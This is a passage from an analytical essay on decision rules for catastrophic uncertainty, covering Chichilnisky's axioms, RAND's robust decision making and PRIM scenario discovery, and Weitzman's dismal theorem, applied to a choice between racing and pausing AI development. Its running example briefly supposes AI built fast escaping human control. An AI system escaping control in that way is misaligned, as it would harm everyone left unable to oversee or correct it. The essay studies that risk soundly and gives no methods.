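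The result would be the same if extinction began at the sixtieth state, with a total chance of about two in a billion billion. But if the value of racing returned to 100 from the thousandth state on, its tail term would be 100 and racing would win for any λ. Extinction in hundreds of states would then count only in proportion to its probability. The tail term gives no weight to any single state or finite number of states, but it does give weight to the endless series as a whole. Mathematicians call a measure with this property purely finitely additive.

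The tail term rewards remote prizes as well as penalizing remote catastrophes, so it is not specifically a measure of fear. An option worth 0 in every ordinary state and 100 in all the remotest ones would gain 100 × (1 − λ) points, even though the prize would almost certainly never arrive.

Chichilnisky's practical example is an electricity company that wants to maximise the expected flow of power while minimising the chance of a blackout. This sensible aim doesn't need new axioms. If the company maximises expected flow minus a fixed penalty times the probability of a blackout, it is maximising ordinary expected utility, with a lower utility for blackouts.

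### One lethal pill in a billion

Chichilnisky and the economist Olivier Chanel offer experiments as evidence that people don't treat rare catastrophes as expected utility predicts. *Valuing life* (Chanel and Chichilnisky, 2011) reports a hypothetical question emailed to members of a French research centre in quantitative economics in February 1998. They were asked to imagine a billion identical pills, one of them lethal, and to say whether they would swallow one for €152,450, tax-free.

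Of the 64 people who answered, 33 refused. A standard expected-utility calculation implies that each person who refused valued their own life at more than €152 trillion, about seven times the world's annual income at the time. Studies of how people trade money against risk usually find values between $1.7 million and $7 million. Ignorance of statistics probably doesn't explain the refusals, since 84% of the respondents had taken or taught graduate courses in the subject.

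In January 2009, 57 of the original respondents and 63 newer members of the centre answered the same question. This time 77 of the 120 refused. Among the 57 who answered twice, twelve had switched from yes to no and three from no to yes, and nine of these fifteen had had children in the meantime. One person who switched to yes explained that they ran much bigger risks in daily life for much smaller rewards.

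That comment is a good reply to the refusals. Chanel and Chichilnisky suggest that people who refused had concentrated on the frightening outcome and disregarded its probability. This may well be true, but disregarding the probability could be a mistake as easily as a reasonable attitude to catastrophe. The question also tests only one probability. Someone could refuse at one in a billion and accept at one in a trillion, which would be consistent with monotone continuity.

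An earlier experiment used imprisonment instead of death. Chanel and Chichilnisky (2009), in *The influence of fear in decisions*, paid 50 students €15 each and excluded eight for inconsistent answers. The students first compared gambles over shorter periods locked in a room with nothing to do, which showed how strongly they disliked different lengths of detention. They then stated what chance of 40 years would make a gamble between three months and 40 years as bad as a guaranteed detention of intermediate length.

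Seventeen of the remaining 42 students gave a probability within a factor of five of the one predicted from their earlier answers. Six gave a much higher probability, and nineteen gave a much lower one, including ten who answered zero. The other nine low answers were between 0.001% and 0.1%, compared with predictions of roughly 1% to 2%.

Those predictions assumed that the disutility of detention rises in proportion to its length, up to 40 years. A student who thought that losing most of adult life was far worse than that could give a much lower probability and still maximise expected utility. The zeros are harder to explain because no finite loss justifies them, though some students may have written zero to mean a very small chance. Chanel and Chichilnisky say that all the answers are compatible with the new axioms. But this means the axioms fit people who follow expected utility as well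 as people who are far more or far less cautious, so the answers give the axioms little support.

### Can anyone calculate the tail term?

A purely finitely additive measure needs infinitely many states, but the pill question involves only a billion possible pills. In a table with finitely many states, all with positive probability, no event is arbitrarily rare. Chichilnisky accepts in her 2009 paper that, without rare events, her approach agrees with expected utility. In *Valuing life*, however, Chanel and Chichilnisky say that with finitely many choices the rule resembles a weighted combination of expected utility and maximin, which is the Hodges and Lehmann score. That score differs from expected utility and violates her linearity axiom. For example, options paying (0, 10) and (10, 0) each have a worst payoff of 0, but their sum, (10, 10), has a worst payoff of 10.

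Even with infinitely many states, options whose payoffs never settle down pose a difficulty. If an option pays 0 in every odd-numbered state and 100 in every even-numbered one, its payoffs have no limiting value. The theorem still requires a tail term for this and every other irregular option, and all these values must be consistent with one another. Chichilnisky acknowledges that extending the tail term to every option requires the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory which says that certain selections exist without giving a way to make them. Lauwers (2010), in *Purely finitely additive measures are non-constructible objects*, proves that the other usual axioms of set theory are not enough to prove that such measures exist.

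Chichilnisky finds this connection interesting and doesn't treat it as a defect. Lopez-Wild (2026) is harsher about merely finitely additive probabilities in general. In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, he argues that agents with limited powers cannot have them as degrees of belief, because none are computable on the kinds of spaces he considers.

In practice, an analyst could consider only options whose payoffs approach a limit, and use that limit. This avoids the axiom of choice, but the analyst would still need to know each option's payoffs in states more remote than any yet studied.

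### Spending on remote dangers

Chichilnisky argues that the acceptable risk depends on what else is at stake, so a society need not spend without limit on preventing a danger, even one that keeps its influence however improbable it becomes. A small chance of death may be worth taking for a billion dollars, or for a drug that could cure an otherwise incurable cancer, even if no chance of death is worth taking for a cent.

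Her formula supports this reply, because bounded payoffs limit the tail term. With λ at 0.95 and payoffs from 0 to 100, removing extinction from all the remotest states raises an option's score by at most 5 points, so a society would give up at most about 5 points in ordinary states to do it. Martin Weitzman's models of climate change, by contrast, allow unlimited losses, and Chanel and Chichilnisky object that this could mean using all current resources to prevent future catastrophes.

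The limit also applies to several dangers together. In Sunstein's example of ten possible catastrophes, the ten would share the weight in the tail term, so preventing all of them could never be worth more than those 5 points. The Hodges and Lehmann score works less well here because, if all ten are equally bad, the worst payoff doesn't improve until all ten are removed.

There is a limit to what the society would give up, but it does not fall as the danger becomes more remote. The society would give up the same 5 points whether the chance of extinction was two in a billion or two in a billion billion. It might also give up more to address this remote risk than to reduce an ordinary one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction, which is hard to defend if the aim is to survive.

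### When both options carry the catastrophe

The example with endless states shows what happens to the choice when the catastrophe moves from one option to the other. In ordinary states racing still pays 100 and pausing 90. In the remotest states, an option either keeps its ordinary payoff or leads to extinction. With λ at 0.85, the scores are:

| Which options lead to extinction in the remotest states | Racing | Pausing | Choice |
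|---|---|---|---|
| Only racing | 85 | 90 | Pausing |
| Only pausing | 100 | 76.5 | Racing |
| Both | 85 | 76.5 | Racing |

If only one option carries the catastrophe, the tail term lowers only that option's score. If both do, the term is 0 for each, and racing wins for any λ above 0 because of its ten-point advantage in ordinary states. A decision maker who adopted the axioms to take extinction seriously would then be choosing based on the losses from delay.

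The two options may instead risk different catastrophes, as in S2 and S3 of the running table. Suppose each of those states stands for an endless series of ever rarer versions of the same danger, all with the same payoffs. If a share w of the tail term's weight goes to S2 and the rest to S3, the term is 80 × (1 − w) for racing and 85 × w for pausing. Pausing scores higher on this term if w is above about 0.48.

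The axioms do not fix w, so someone has to decide how much weight to give an extremely unlikely loss of control over AI relative to an equally unlikely catastrophe that AI would have prevented. The threshold is the same as the break-even odds between S2 and S3, so these weights play the same role in the tail term as the probabilities that the decision maker could not estimate.

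## RAND's robust decision making and scenario discovery, from 2003

Robust decision making (RDM) uses regret, as Savage did, but it is an iterative process rather than a rule applied once to a fixed table. Analysts use a computer model to generate thousands of futures, test policies in them, look for the futures in which a promising policy does badly, and revise that policy. They consider probabilities only at the end, when they ask how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be for another policy to be better.

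The method came out of RAND in the early 1990s. RAND analysts Robert Lempert and Steven Popper were working separately on problems such as climate change and eastern Europe's move to market economies. Their colleague Steven Bankes, a computer scientist, wanted to know how an imperfect model could still help with a decision. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) combined their ideas in a study of economic growth and pollution over the twenty-first century.

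They designed the method for what they call deep uncertainty, a phrase they took from a talk by Kenneth Arrow. It covers decisions where the parties don't know, or can't agree on, at least one of the following:

- how the important factors affect one another
- how probable the different possibilities are
- how good or bad the outcomes would be

So far, ignorance has meant only that the probabilities are unknown. People who argue about racing and pausing often also disagree about the payoffs and about how AI might escape control.

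### From a fixed table to a search

An RDM study starts with four lists: the uncertain factors that the decision maker doesn't control, the available actions, the ways in which these might combine to produce results, and the standards for judging the results. In the terms of the running table, the policies are the rows and the computed futures are the columns. Each standard gives its own set of payoffs, so people with different values can use the same study. The analysts then work through a cycle:

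1. They frame the decision by drawing up the four lists, ideally with the people it affects.
2. They propose some policies.
3. They use a computer model to work out the result of each policy in anything from hundreds to millions of futures.
4. They calculate each policy's regret in each future.
5. They take the policy that looks best and search for futures in which its regret is high.
6. They change the policy to deal with those futures, or invent a new one, and return to step 3.

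Analysts calculate regret with Savage's formula, separately for each standard. They sometimes divide the regret by the best result available in the same future to get relative regret, because falling $100 short matters more if the best policy would have earned $200 than if it would have earned $1 million.

Lempert and colleagues call a policy robust if its regret is small across a wide range of futures and by several standards. This differs from minimising the largest regret. Suppose that, out of a thousand futures, one policy has a regret of 5 in 990 and 60 in the other ten, while a second has a regret of 50 in all of them. Minimax regret selects the second. An RDM analyst would start with the first and try to reduce its regret in the ten bad futures.

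The RAND researchers departed from Savage's minimax regret because it can depend on a very improbable disaster, and because members of a group can manipulate it by misreporting their beliefs. But their own definition of robustness doesn't specify how many futures with high regret are too many, so two analysts could look at the same results and disagree about which policy is robust.

In the running table, suppose a regret of 50 or more counts as a failure. Racing then fails only in S2 and pausing only in S3. An RDM analyst would look for a third policy rather than try to break this tie. The partial slowdown with payoffs of 95, 40, 40 and 0 would pass, since its largest regret is 45. It is harder to tell whether any real policy has payoffs like those.

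### How the 2003 study revised its policies

The growth and pollution study used a model called Wonderland, which divides the world into a rich North and a poor South. The results depend heavily on how fast each region reduces its pollution per unit of output. If pollution per unit falls faster than the economy grows, total pollution declines without any new policy. Lempert and colleagues judged the results by four standards, which covered either the North or the whole world and gave different weight to the environment.

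They began with sixteen fixed policies, none of which proved robust. Each sped up the yearly fall in pollution per unit of output by 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points in the North and by one of the same amounts in the South. A modest policy of one point in each region had little or no regret across almost all of a grid of 121 futures when judged by living standards in the North. When judged by a measure that included the whole world and its environment, it had very high regret wherever economic growth outpaced the fall in pollution per unit of output. A more aggressive policy did well in those futures but cost too much in futures where the problem would largely have gone away without it.

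A more conventional test, against three written scenarios, would not have revealed that the modest policy could fail. The Global Scenario Group, a group of researchers, had described three contrasting futures for the century, including a slide into social breakdown. The policy had little or no regret by any of the four standards in Wonderland's versions of all three, but it failed in a slightly different version of the breakdown.

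Since fixed policies failed, Lempert and colleagues tried one under which governments would adjust their measures every year to stop pollution per unit of output from rising after 2010. This looked robust at first, but a computer search found a future in which reducing pollution in the South cost about ten times as much as it had in the past. The policy made the South keep reducing pollution anyway, and the South's economic growth collapsed. By the broadest standard, the result was −7%, compared with 6% for the best policy on the menu, so the regret was 13 points.

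The next version kept the same goal but relaxed it whenever the yearly cost exceeded 1% of GDP. In "Shaping the Future" (*Scientific American*, 2005), Popper, Lempert and Bankes suggested a similar "safety valve" for climate policy, to ensure that emissions fall without excessive cost.

The safety valve did well in almost every future, but the search found one where it did badly. Pollution causes waves of epidemics in the South, whose leaders place no value on health. The cost limit allows pollution to keep growing, and the result is −10%. Even the best policy considered achieves only −2%, so the safety valve's regret is 8 points. That figure leaves out the loss that none of these policies could prevent, just as regret leaves out S4 in the running table.

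Lempert and colleagues responded by suggesting additional options, public health and education policies, which Wonderland could not represent. If every available option ends badly, looking for a new one is often more useful than choosing carefully among the bad ones. Maximin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz criterion do not help with this search, because they only compare options that are already listed.

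### Scenario discovery

Finding a single worst future is of limited use to policymakers, who need to know which general conditions to worry about. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, describes scenario discovery as using algorithms to identify sets of plausible conditions under which a policy may have unacceptable results. Decision makers can then hedge against them.

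The analysts first run a policy in many futures, usually drawing the value of each uncertain factor evenly from its range. They mark each future 1 if it is of interest, usually because the policy fails there, and 0 otherwise.

They also have to decide what counts as failure. It can be high regret, as in the 2003 study, or failure to reach a goal, as in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015). The choice matters when some catastrophes are unavoidable. In a future like S4, every policy fails if the goal is survival, but none fails if the test is regret.

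An algorithm then looks for a simple description of the failing futures. *REDS* (2019), a paper on improving scenario discovery, gives the usual form, which for two factors is:

IF factor 1 lies between a and b AND factor 2 lies between c and d, THEN the policy fails

On a graph with one axis for each factor, this rule is a rectangle. With more factors it is a box in more dimensions.

The most common algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. The documentation for TMIP-EMAT, a software toolkit for transport planners, describes its main loop:

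1. Start with a box that contains all the futures.
2. For each factor, try slicing a thin strip off the top or bottom of its range.
3. Make the cut that most improves the concentration of failing futures in the box.
4. Repeat with the smaller box until a stopping rule applies.

PRIM is "patient" because each cut removes only a little of the data. The cuts produce a series of boxes, and analysts compare them using three measures:

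- **Coverage** is the number of failing futures in the box divided by the number of failing futures overall.
- **Density** is the number of failing futures in the box divided by the number of all futures in it.
- **Interpretability** is how easy the box is to understand, which mainly depends on how few factors it restricts.

### A small example

Take a five-year pause on advanced AI and suppose that another catastrophe strikes during it, as in S3. Two things are uncertain: the year in which it strikes, and the share of the damage that fully developed AI could prevent. Assume that racing would have been safe and would have improved AI steadily, reaching full development in year five. If preventing all the damage is worth 100 points, the regret of pausing is 100 × share × year / 5. These are the results for 25 futures, with regrets of 50 or more in bold:

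| Share of damage AI could prevent | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 40% | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 40 |
| 60% | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 | **60** |
| 80% | 16 | 32 | 48 | **64** | **80** |
| 100% | 20 | 40 | **60** | **80** | **100** |

If a regret of 50 or more counts as failure, the pause fails in six futures out of 25. PRIM can cut years 1 and 2 and the two lowest shares without losing any of the six. After that, each cut raises density but reduces coverage:

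| Box | Futures inside | Failing futures inside | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 25 | 6 | 24% | 100% |
| Year 3 or later, share of 60% or more | 9 | 6 | 67% | 100% |
| Year 4 or later, share of 60% or more | 6 | 5 | 83% | 83% |
| Year 4 or later, share of 80% or more | 4 | 4 | 100% | 67% |

An analyst might choose the box with 83% on both measures, which means the pause is likely to fail if a catastrophe comes late and AI could have prevented most of the damage. The analyst could then revise the policy, for example by reviewing the pause after three years and ending it if AI looks likely to help with the threats foreseen at that time.

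No box reaches 100% on both measures, because the edge of the failing region slants across the table while a box's sides run along its rows and columns. Parker and colleagues used clustering algorithms and principal components, a statistical technique that combines factors. Combining the factors lets the box tilt and follow the edge more closely, but the resulting rule is harder to explain because it restricts a mixture of the year and the share instead of each one separately.

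PRIM also has weaknesses that a table this small doesn't show. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) points out that it can settle on a box that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, and that it can overfit by picking up accidents of the sample. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert's 2010 paper *Thinking Inside the Box* uses a statistical test for each factor in the rule to guard against overfitting.

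Another check is to rerun PRIM on parts of the data and see whether the same factors reappear. In a renewable fuels case, nine factors reappeared in 50% to 70% of the reruns matched for coverage, and in 80% to 100% of those matched for density. The explanation for why a policy fails can therefore depend partly on which futures the computer happened to sample.

### Water, renewable energy and climate

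Planners traditionally write a few scenarios first and then test policies against them. Groves and Lempert (2007), in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*, reversed the order for water management in California. They ran many computer simulations, used statistics to find the cases that mattered most to the decision, and suggested narrative scenarios based on those cases. The Uncertain Futures website reports that planners later tested strategies for the Central Valley against such a scenario in the 2013 California Water Plan. The strategies had to supply cities and farms while leaving enough water in the rivers.

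Bryant and Lempert's 2010 paper applied scenario discovery to renewable energy. The uncertain factors included the supply of biomass, the cost of making fuel from cellulose and the response of oil markets to prices. Bryant later shared the data, which EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* uses to teach the method. With the data, other people can change the definition of failure and see whether the original description still holds.

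A much larger study, *Large Ensemble Analytic Framework for Consequence Driven Discovery of Climate Change Scenarios* (2018), used 33,750 scenarios from a climate-policy model. Its premise was that very different social and economic developments can lead to the same climate outcome. The researchers searched the results for the assumptions most closely tied to high or low costs of cutting emissions, rather than assuming in advance which developments would make cuts expensive.

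These applications show that analysts can find the conditions that matter in complicated models. It is harder to show that the resulting policies work better, because nobody can try two policies for California's water under the same weather and compare the results.

### How likely would the failures have to be?

Even after several revisions, a policy usually fails in some futures. The analysts can then calculate how likely those futures would have to be for another policy to be better, which is a form of break-even odds.

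In the example of the five-year pause, the average regret is 74 in the six failing futures and 24 in the other nineteen. Suppose a shorter pause has a regret of 40 in every future. Let q be the total probability of the failing futures, and assume that futures within each group are equally likely. The expected regret of the five-year pause is then:

74q + 24(1 − q)

This is more than 40 if q is above 0.32, so the shorter pause is better if the failing futures have a combined chance of more than 32%.

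Lempert and colleagues did the same for the safety valve. It had a regret above 2% in 51 of 2,278 futures. Among the alternatives, the policy with the lowest average regret in those 51 futures set looser pollution limits but enforced them whatever the cost. To compare the two, they gave each failing future φ times the weight of each of the others:

expected regret = (2,227 × [average regret in the other futures] + 51φ × [average regret in the failing futures]) / (2,227 + 51φ)

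The alternative became better only when φ was nearly 10. They concluded that policymakers should keep the safety valve unless they believe a failing future is about ten times as likely as any other.

The factor of ten makes the failures sound remote because it applies to each future separately. Together, the 51 futures would have a probability of about 18%. A policymaker who finds "ten times as likely" far-fetched might still find an 18% chance that any of the 51 will happen plausible.

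The factor also depends on how many futures the computer samples from each region. In the pause example, the 32% threshold means each failing future is about 1.5 times as likely as each of the others. If the analyst sampled twice as many failing futures with the same average regret, the factor would halve but the threshold would still be 32%. Reporting the total probability is therefore clearer.

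Both calculations treat all the futures within a group as equally likely. This applies the Laplace rule within each group, so the results still depend on how someone divides the possibilities. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and note that analysts could use other distributions. They describe their approach as consistent with Bayesian theory but the reverse of normal Bayesian practice, which begins by asking experts for probabilities. RDM still needs probabilities, but it reduces a long list of uncertain factors to a few comparisons that people can discuss directly.

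### What the analysts choose by hand

Someone has to decide how far each factor can vary. If they widen a range and the policy fails in the added futures, it looks less robust even though they have learned nothing new about the world. Lempert and colleagues advise including too many futures rather than too few, because analysts can later inspect the important ones and remove any that prove implausible, but they may never examine a future left out at the start.

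This advice is sensible, but it brings in rough probability judgements before the final step. In the worst future for the safety valve, for example, southern leaders care nothing about health, and Lempert and colleagues expected that people in a real policy exercise might reject that future as too perverse. Rejecting it would be much like Gardiner's restriction of maximin to realistic threats.

Analysts also choose the threshold for failure. In the pause example, lowering it from 50 to 40 raises the number of failing futures from six to ten, and raising it to 70 reduces the number to three. Analysts can repeat the search at several thresholds and report whether the same conditions appear each time. If they don't, the description of the failing futures depends as much on the threshold as on the policy.

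Because RDM uses regret, Chernoff's objection about the menu of options applies to it too. This is less of a problem while analysts are looking for better policies, since a new policy that does very well in one future shows what is achievable there. It matters more when they count failures at the end, because adding an option that nobody would choose can raise another policy's regret above the failure threshold.

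A model may also be unable to simulate the catastrophe people fear. Lempert and colleagues considered using International Futures, a detailed model of 162 countries, but it assumes that markets allocate resources effectively throughout the century. It therefore can't generate a future in which markets and institutions break down. More runs would not help, because every run would include the same assumption.

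Their remedies are to use several models based on different theories and to ask people for surprises. They asked a group of RAND experts to think of something that would defeat the safety valve. The group suggested a technological leap, a global epidemic, and a future generation that lives in virtual worlds and cares about nothing familiar to people today. None of these seriously challenged the policy, although the technological leap lowered the break-even factor from nearly ten to about five. A factor of about five corresponds to a total probability of about 12% for the failing futures.

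Lempert and colleagues admit that the experts could have cast doubt on the safety valve with more time or a model that allowed larger changes. They also present the study as a demonstration, without the detail or public involvement that a real policy would need. Passing such a test is better evidence than doing well in three written scenarios, but it can't show that a policy is safe from disasters that neither the experts nor the model builders thought of.

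### Proposals for AI policy

Some people want to use these methods in AI governance. One proposal from 2026 is for a shared model that would generate tens of thousands of futures. Policy institutes could adapt the model to test their own plans. Its uncertain factors could include whether China blockades or invades Taiwan, whether the island's chip factories survive, and whether the Dutch government restricts exports of chip-making machines. PRIM would identify the conditions under which a plan fails. The institutes would prepare alternatives and watch for signs of those conditions developing.

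No full study of this kind seems to exist as of October 2026, though RAND has published papers on AI strategy that year. Such a study would need to test several AI policies against a large set of possible futures, describe where each policy fails, and report how likely those failures would have to be to change which policy is best to choose.

The method seems best suited to questions about chips and trade, where analysts have data and understand many of the causes. Racing and pausing are harder to model, because there is no accepted account of how AI built fast might escape control or how much extra safety work would prevent it. If a model's builders assumed that developers always notice and correct dangerous behaviour in time, the model could never produce S2. Racing would then look robust because the model's assumptions ruled out that outcome, just as those of International Futures rule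 out a breakdown of markets. If several institutes shared one model, an omission could lead them all to make the same mistake.

RDM also relies heavily on adaptive policies, which need early warnings. The safety valve works because governments can see costs rising from year to year and relax the goal. With AI, laboratories and governments may keep the relevant information secret until little time is left to respond. If the first clear sign of danger were a system that people could no longer control, a plan to race now and slow down later would fail, even if it were well designed for the other futures.

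## Regret when extinction counts as an unbounded loss, from 2009

Regret is the difference between two payoffs, so both Savage's rule and RDM depend on how bad extinction is compared with other outcomes. The running table gives extinction a payoff of 0, which makes the loss finite. If the loss is much larger but still finite, minimax regret selects pausing by the same five points. If the loss is infinite, minimax regret gives no answer.

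### Making extinction worse

Suppose extinction has a payoff of −X instead of 0. The best available payoffs in the four states are then 100, 85, 80 and −X. Neither racing nor pausing has any regret in S4. Racing's largest regret is 85 + X, in S2, and pausing's is 80 + X, in S3. Pausing's largest regret is 5 lower whatever X is, so minimax regret selects pausing.

The decision maker would accept a chance of extinction of up to 10 / (100 + X) to avoid the delay in S1. This limit is 10% in the original table and falls to 0.1% if X is 9,900.

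With probabilities, racing has the higher expected utility when:

10p1 + (80 + X)p3 > (85 + X)p2

Moving the terms that contain X to one side gives:

10p1 + 80p3 − 85p2 > X(p2 − p3)

As X grows, the left side doesn't change, but the right side becomes very large if S2 is more probable than S3 and very negative if S2 is less probable. For a large enough X, the decision maker should therefore pause if S2 is more probable and race if S3 is. The delay and the quality of the rescued futures matter only if the two probabilities are almost equal.

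With S1 at 70% and S3 at 10%, the figures are:

| X | Largest regret of racing | Largest regret of pausing | Racing has the higher expected utility if S2 is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 80 | 17.6% |
| 100 | 185 | 180 | 13.5% |
| 1,000 | 1,085 | 1,080 | 10.6% |
| 9,900 | 9,985 | 9,980 | 10.07% |

This makes an earlier objection to minimax regret more serious. If X is 9,900 and S2 has a probability of 5%, racing's expected utility is about 506 points higher, almost all from the lower chance of extinction. Minimax regret would still select pausing for the sake of five points.

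If X is infinite, even the five-point difference disappears, because 85 plus infinity equals 80 plus infinity. Both options then have infinite maximum regret, so they tie again. In S4 the regret would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. We could reasonably call it zero, since both options lead to the same outcome, but their largest regrets would still tie.

Expected utility also fails when extinction is infinitely bad, because any option with any chance of extinction has an expected utility of minus infinity. A plan with a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction therefore ties with one that is almost certain to kill everyone. People who call extinction infinitely bad presumably want to avoid it more, but if they mean it literally, expected utility gives them no reason to prefer the safer plan.

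### Weitzman's dismal theorem

This became a practical problem in climate economics. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that ordinary uncertainty about how the climate works can make expected costs and benefits infinite. From 22 published studies and a rough allowance for greenhouse gases that warming itself might release, he estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming over about two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He described these figures as extremely crude guesses, but argued that crude guesses about extremes are unavoidable and that they matter.

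The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Let present consumption be 1 and future consumption, after climate damage, be C. An extra unit of future consumption is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η at 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth.
2. Suppose the logarithm of C has a normal distribution with a known spread. Terrible outcomes are then so improbable that the expected worth of an extra unit is finite.
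3. In reality, people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Allowing for this turns the normal distribution into a Student t distribution, which has "fat tails", meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls much more slowly.
4. As outcomes get worse, the worth of an extra unit now rises faster than their probability falls, so its expected worth is infinite. More observations don't help as long as their number is finite.

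Weitzman then removed the infinity by setting a floor under consumption. He derived the floor from the value a society places on its own survival, by analogy with the payments people accept for taking small risks of death. His dismal theorem states that as this value grows without limit, so does the expected worth of an extra unit of future consumption.

A finite floor gives an answer that depends heavily on where the floor is. In one of Weitzman's examples, survival is worth 1,000 times consumption per person, and society should give up about 83% of its consumption to prevent a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If survival is worth 100 times consumption, the share falls to about a third by the same formula. Few people could say which of those values is right, or justify choosing either over a figure ten times larger.

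Weitzman listed about half a dozen other disasters that might be comparable to climate change, including pandemics, asteroids and "runaway computer systems". His intuition in 2009 was that none of them was nearly as critical.

### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He gave a simplified version in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). Suppose utility near zero consumption is proportional to −c^(1−α), and the probability density there is proportional to c^k. A higher α means more aversion to risk, and a lower k means a fatter tail. Expected utility is finite if k + 2 is greater than α, so a fat tail makes it infinite only when risk aversion is also high enough. For example, expected utility is finite with α at 2.5 and k at 1.5, but infinite with α at 3.5 and k at 1.

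Nordhaus also objected to letting utility fall to minus infinity. A society with such a utility function would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks of extinction when removing them would be ruinously expensive, so he preferred to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad. Weitzman's floor already does this, however. The asteroid example doesn't settle the remaining dispute, which is whether a calculation that depends so much on the floor is useful.

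His most useful point for choosing between racing and pausing is that the dismal theorem doesn't include policies. It shows that the expected loss may be infinite, but a decision maker needs to know how much each option would change that loss. If the worst asteroids would destroy humanity whatever anyone did, they would be irrelevant to the choice of policy. S4 is a catastrophe of this kind, but S2 and S3 are not.

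Nordhaus thought that evidence from the distant past put a fairly high but secure upper limit on how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide. Historical collapses in consumption also didn't seem to have a fat enough tail for the theorem to apply. Such records are useful evidence about wars and depressions, but they provide little evidence about a kind of disaster that has never happened.

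### Carbon taxes chosen by percentiles of regret

Howard Raiffa had recommended minimax regret for cases where expected utility is undefined. In *Climate Policy under Fat-Tailed Risk*, Anthoff and Tol (2010) tried it on FUND, a climate-economy model with nearly 900 uncertain parameters. They gave each parameter a probability distribution, more often from expert guesses than from published estimates. They then ran the model with the same 10,000 random sets of parameter values for each of 51 initial carbon taxes, from $0 to $500 per tonne of carbon. This let them find the best tax for each set and the regret of all the others.

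Some combinations of parameters in FUND produced a catastrophe, although the model doesn't assume one. Without a carbon tax, average welfare was still drifting after 9,000 runs, as it would if the true average didn't exist.

The largest regret was no more reliable. If regret has no upper limit, the largest value in 10,000 runs is only the worst that the computer happened to find, and another 10,000 runs might find a worse one. Anthoff and Tol therefore minimised high percentiles of regret instead. At the 95th percentile, for example, they chose the tax whose regret was below the lowest possible level in 95% of futures. They also tried two criteria of their own, one that reduces the risk in the worst part of the welfare distribution and another that makes its tail as thin as possible. The taxes were:

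| Criterion | Initial tax in 2010, per tonne of carbon |
|---|---|
| Highest expected welfare | $120 |
| Lowest regret at the 50th or 75th percentile | $100 |
| Lowest regret at the 90th percentile | $140 |
| Lowest regret at the 95th, 99th or 99.5th percentile | $170 |
| Lowest regret at the 99.9th percentile | $100 |
| Least risk in the worst half of outcomes | $150 |
| Least risk in the worst quarter or tenth | $110 |
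| Least risk in the worst 5% | $120 |
| Least risk in the worst 1% | $330 |
| Least risk in the worst 0.1% | $20 or more |
| Thinnest tail | $50 or $110 |

(The detailed results give $110 for the thinnest tail and the conclusion gives $50, which Anthoff and Tol repeat in the abstract of the 2014 journal version. A tax of $120 per tonne of carbon is about $33 per tonne of carbon dioxide.)

None of the criteria supports an unlimited tax. A very high tax slows economic growth enough to make disastrously low welfare more likely, so taxes that are too low or too high both risk catastrophe, as in S2 and S3. Anthoff and Tol's results differ from minimax regret on the running table because a tax can be set anywhere between the extremes, and moderate taxes reduced both dangers in this model.

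Other studies give the dismal theorem mixed support. Hwang, Reynès and Tol (2013), in a paper also titled *Climate Policy Under Fat-Tailed Risk*, used a different model and found that the best tax rises with uncertainty about the climate, but doesn't accelerate as Weitzman's theorem implies. In *Testing the Dismal Theorem* (2022), Anthoff and Tol estimated how fat the tails were in three models. Two didn't support the theorem, and the third did at low discount rates. A wider set of published estimates couldn't rule it out.

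Using percentiles makes the calculation possible, but it requires probabilities, which minimax regret was supposed to avoid. It also requires a cutoff, and the running table shows that the choice of cutoff can change which option is preferred. If the four states have probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, then at the 85th percentile racing has a regret of 0 and pausing has a regret of 10, so racing is preferred because of the delay. At the 95th, the regrets are 85 + X for racing and 80 + X for pausing, so pausing is preferred by five points, or the two tie if X is infinite. In this table, a percentile either leaves out both catastrophes or brings back the original problem of unbounded regret.

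Anthoff and Tol had a different worry, that a small regret doesn't guarantee an acceptable result. They thought a small improvement in a disastrous future might matter more than a large one in a comfortable future. That is a good reason to check how the payoffs are measured, because if they already reflect how much an improvement matters to people who have almost nothing, so does regret.

### A compromise between discount rates

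Climate policy also depends on the discount rate, which is how much less a cost counts for each year it lies in the future. At 7% a year, a $1,000 loss a century from now counts for about $1 today, while at 1% it counts for about $370. Economists disagree about the rate partly because they can't predict economic growth and partly because they disagree about what people owe later generations.

DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, used minimax regret to avoid choosing one discount rate in advance. Their earlier minimax-regret study, *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis* (2021), treated only the climate as uncertain. In the 2022 paper, they paired each of six climate models with each of seven discount rates, from 1% to 7%, making 42 states. They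 compared 43 policies, the best one for each state plus doing nothing, and measured regret in total discounted costs, including climate damage.

In all nine combinations of assumptions tested about the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming, minimax regret selected a policy designed for a 2% discount rate. Peak warming stayed below 2°C in seven of them, even if the most sensitive climate model was right. In the other two, where cutting emissions was most expensive, warming peaked at about 2.2°C and 2.7°C.

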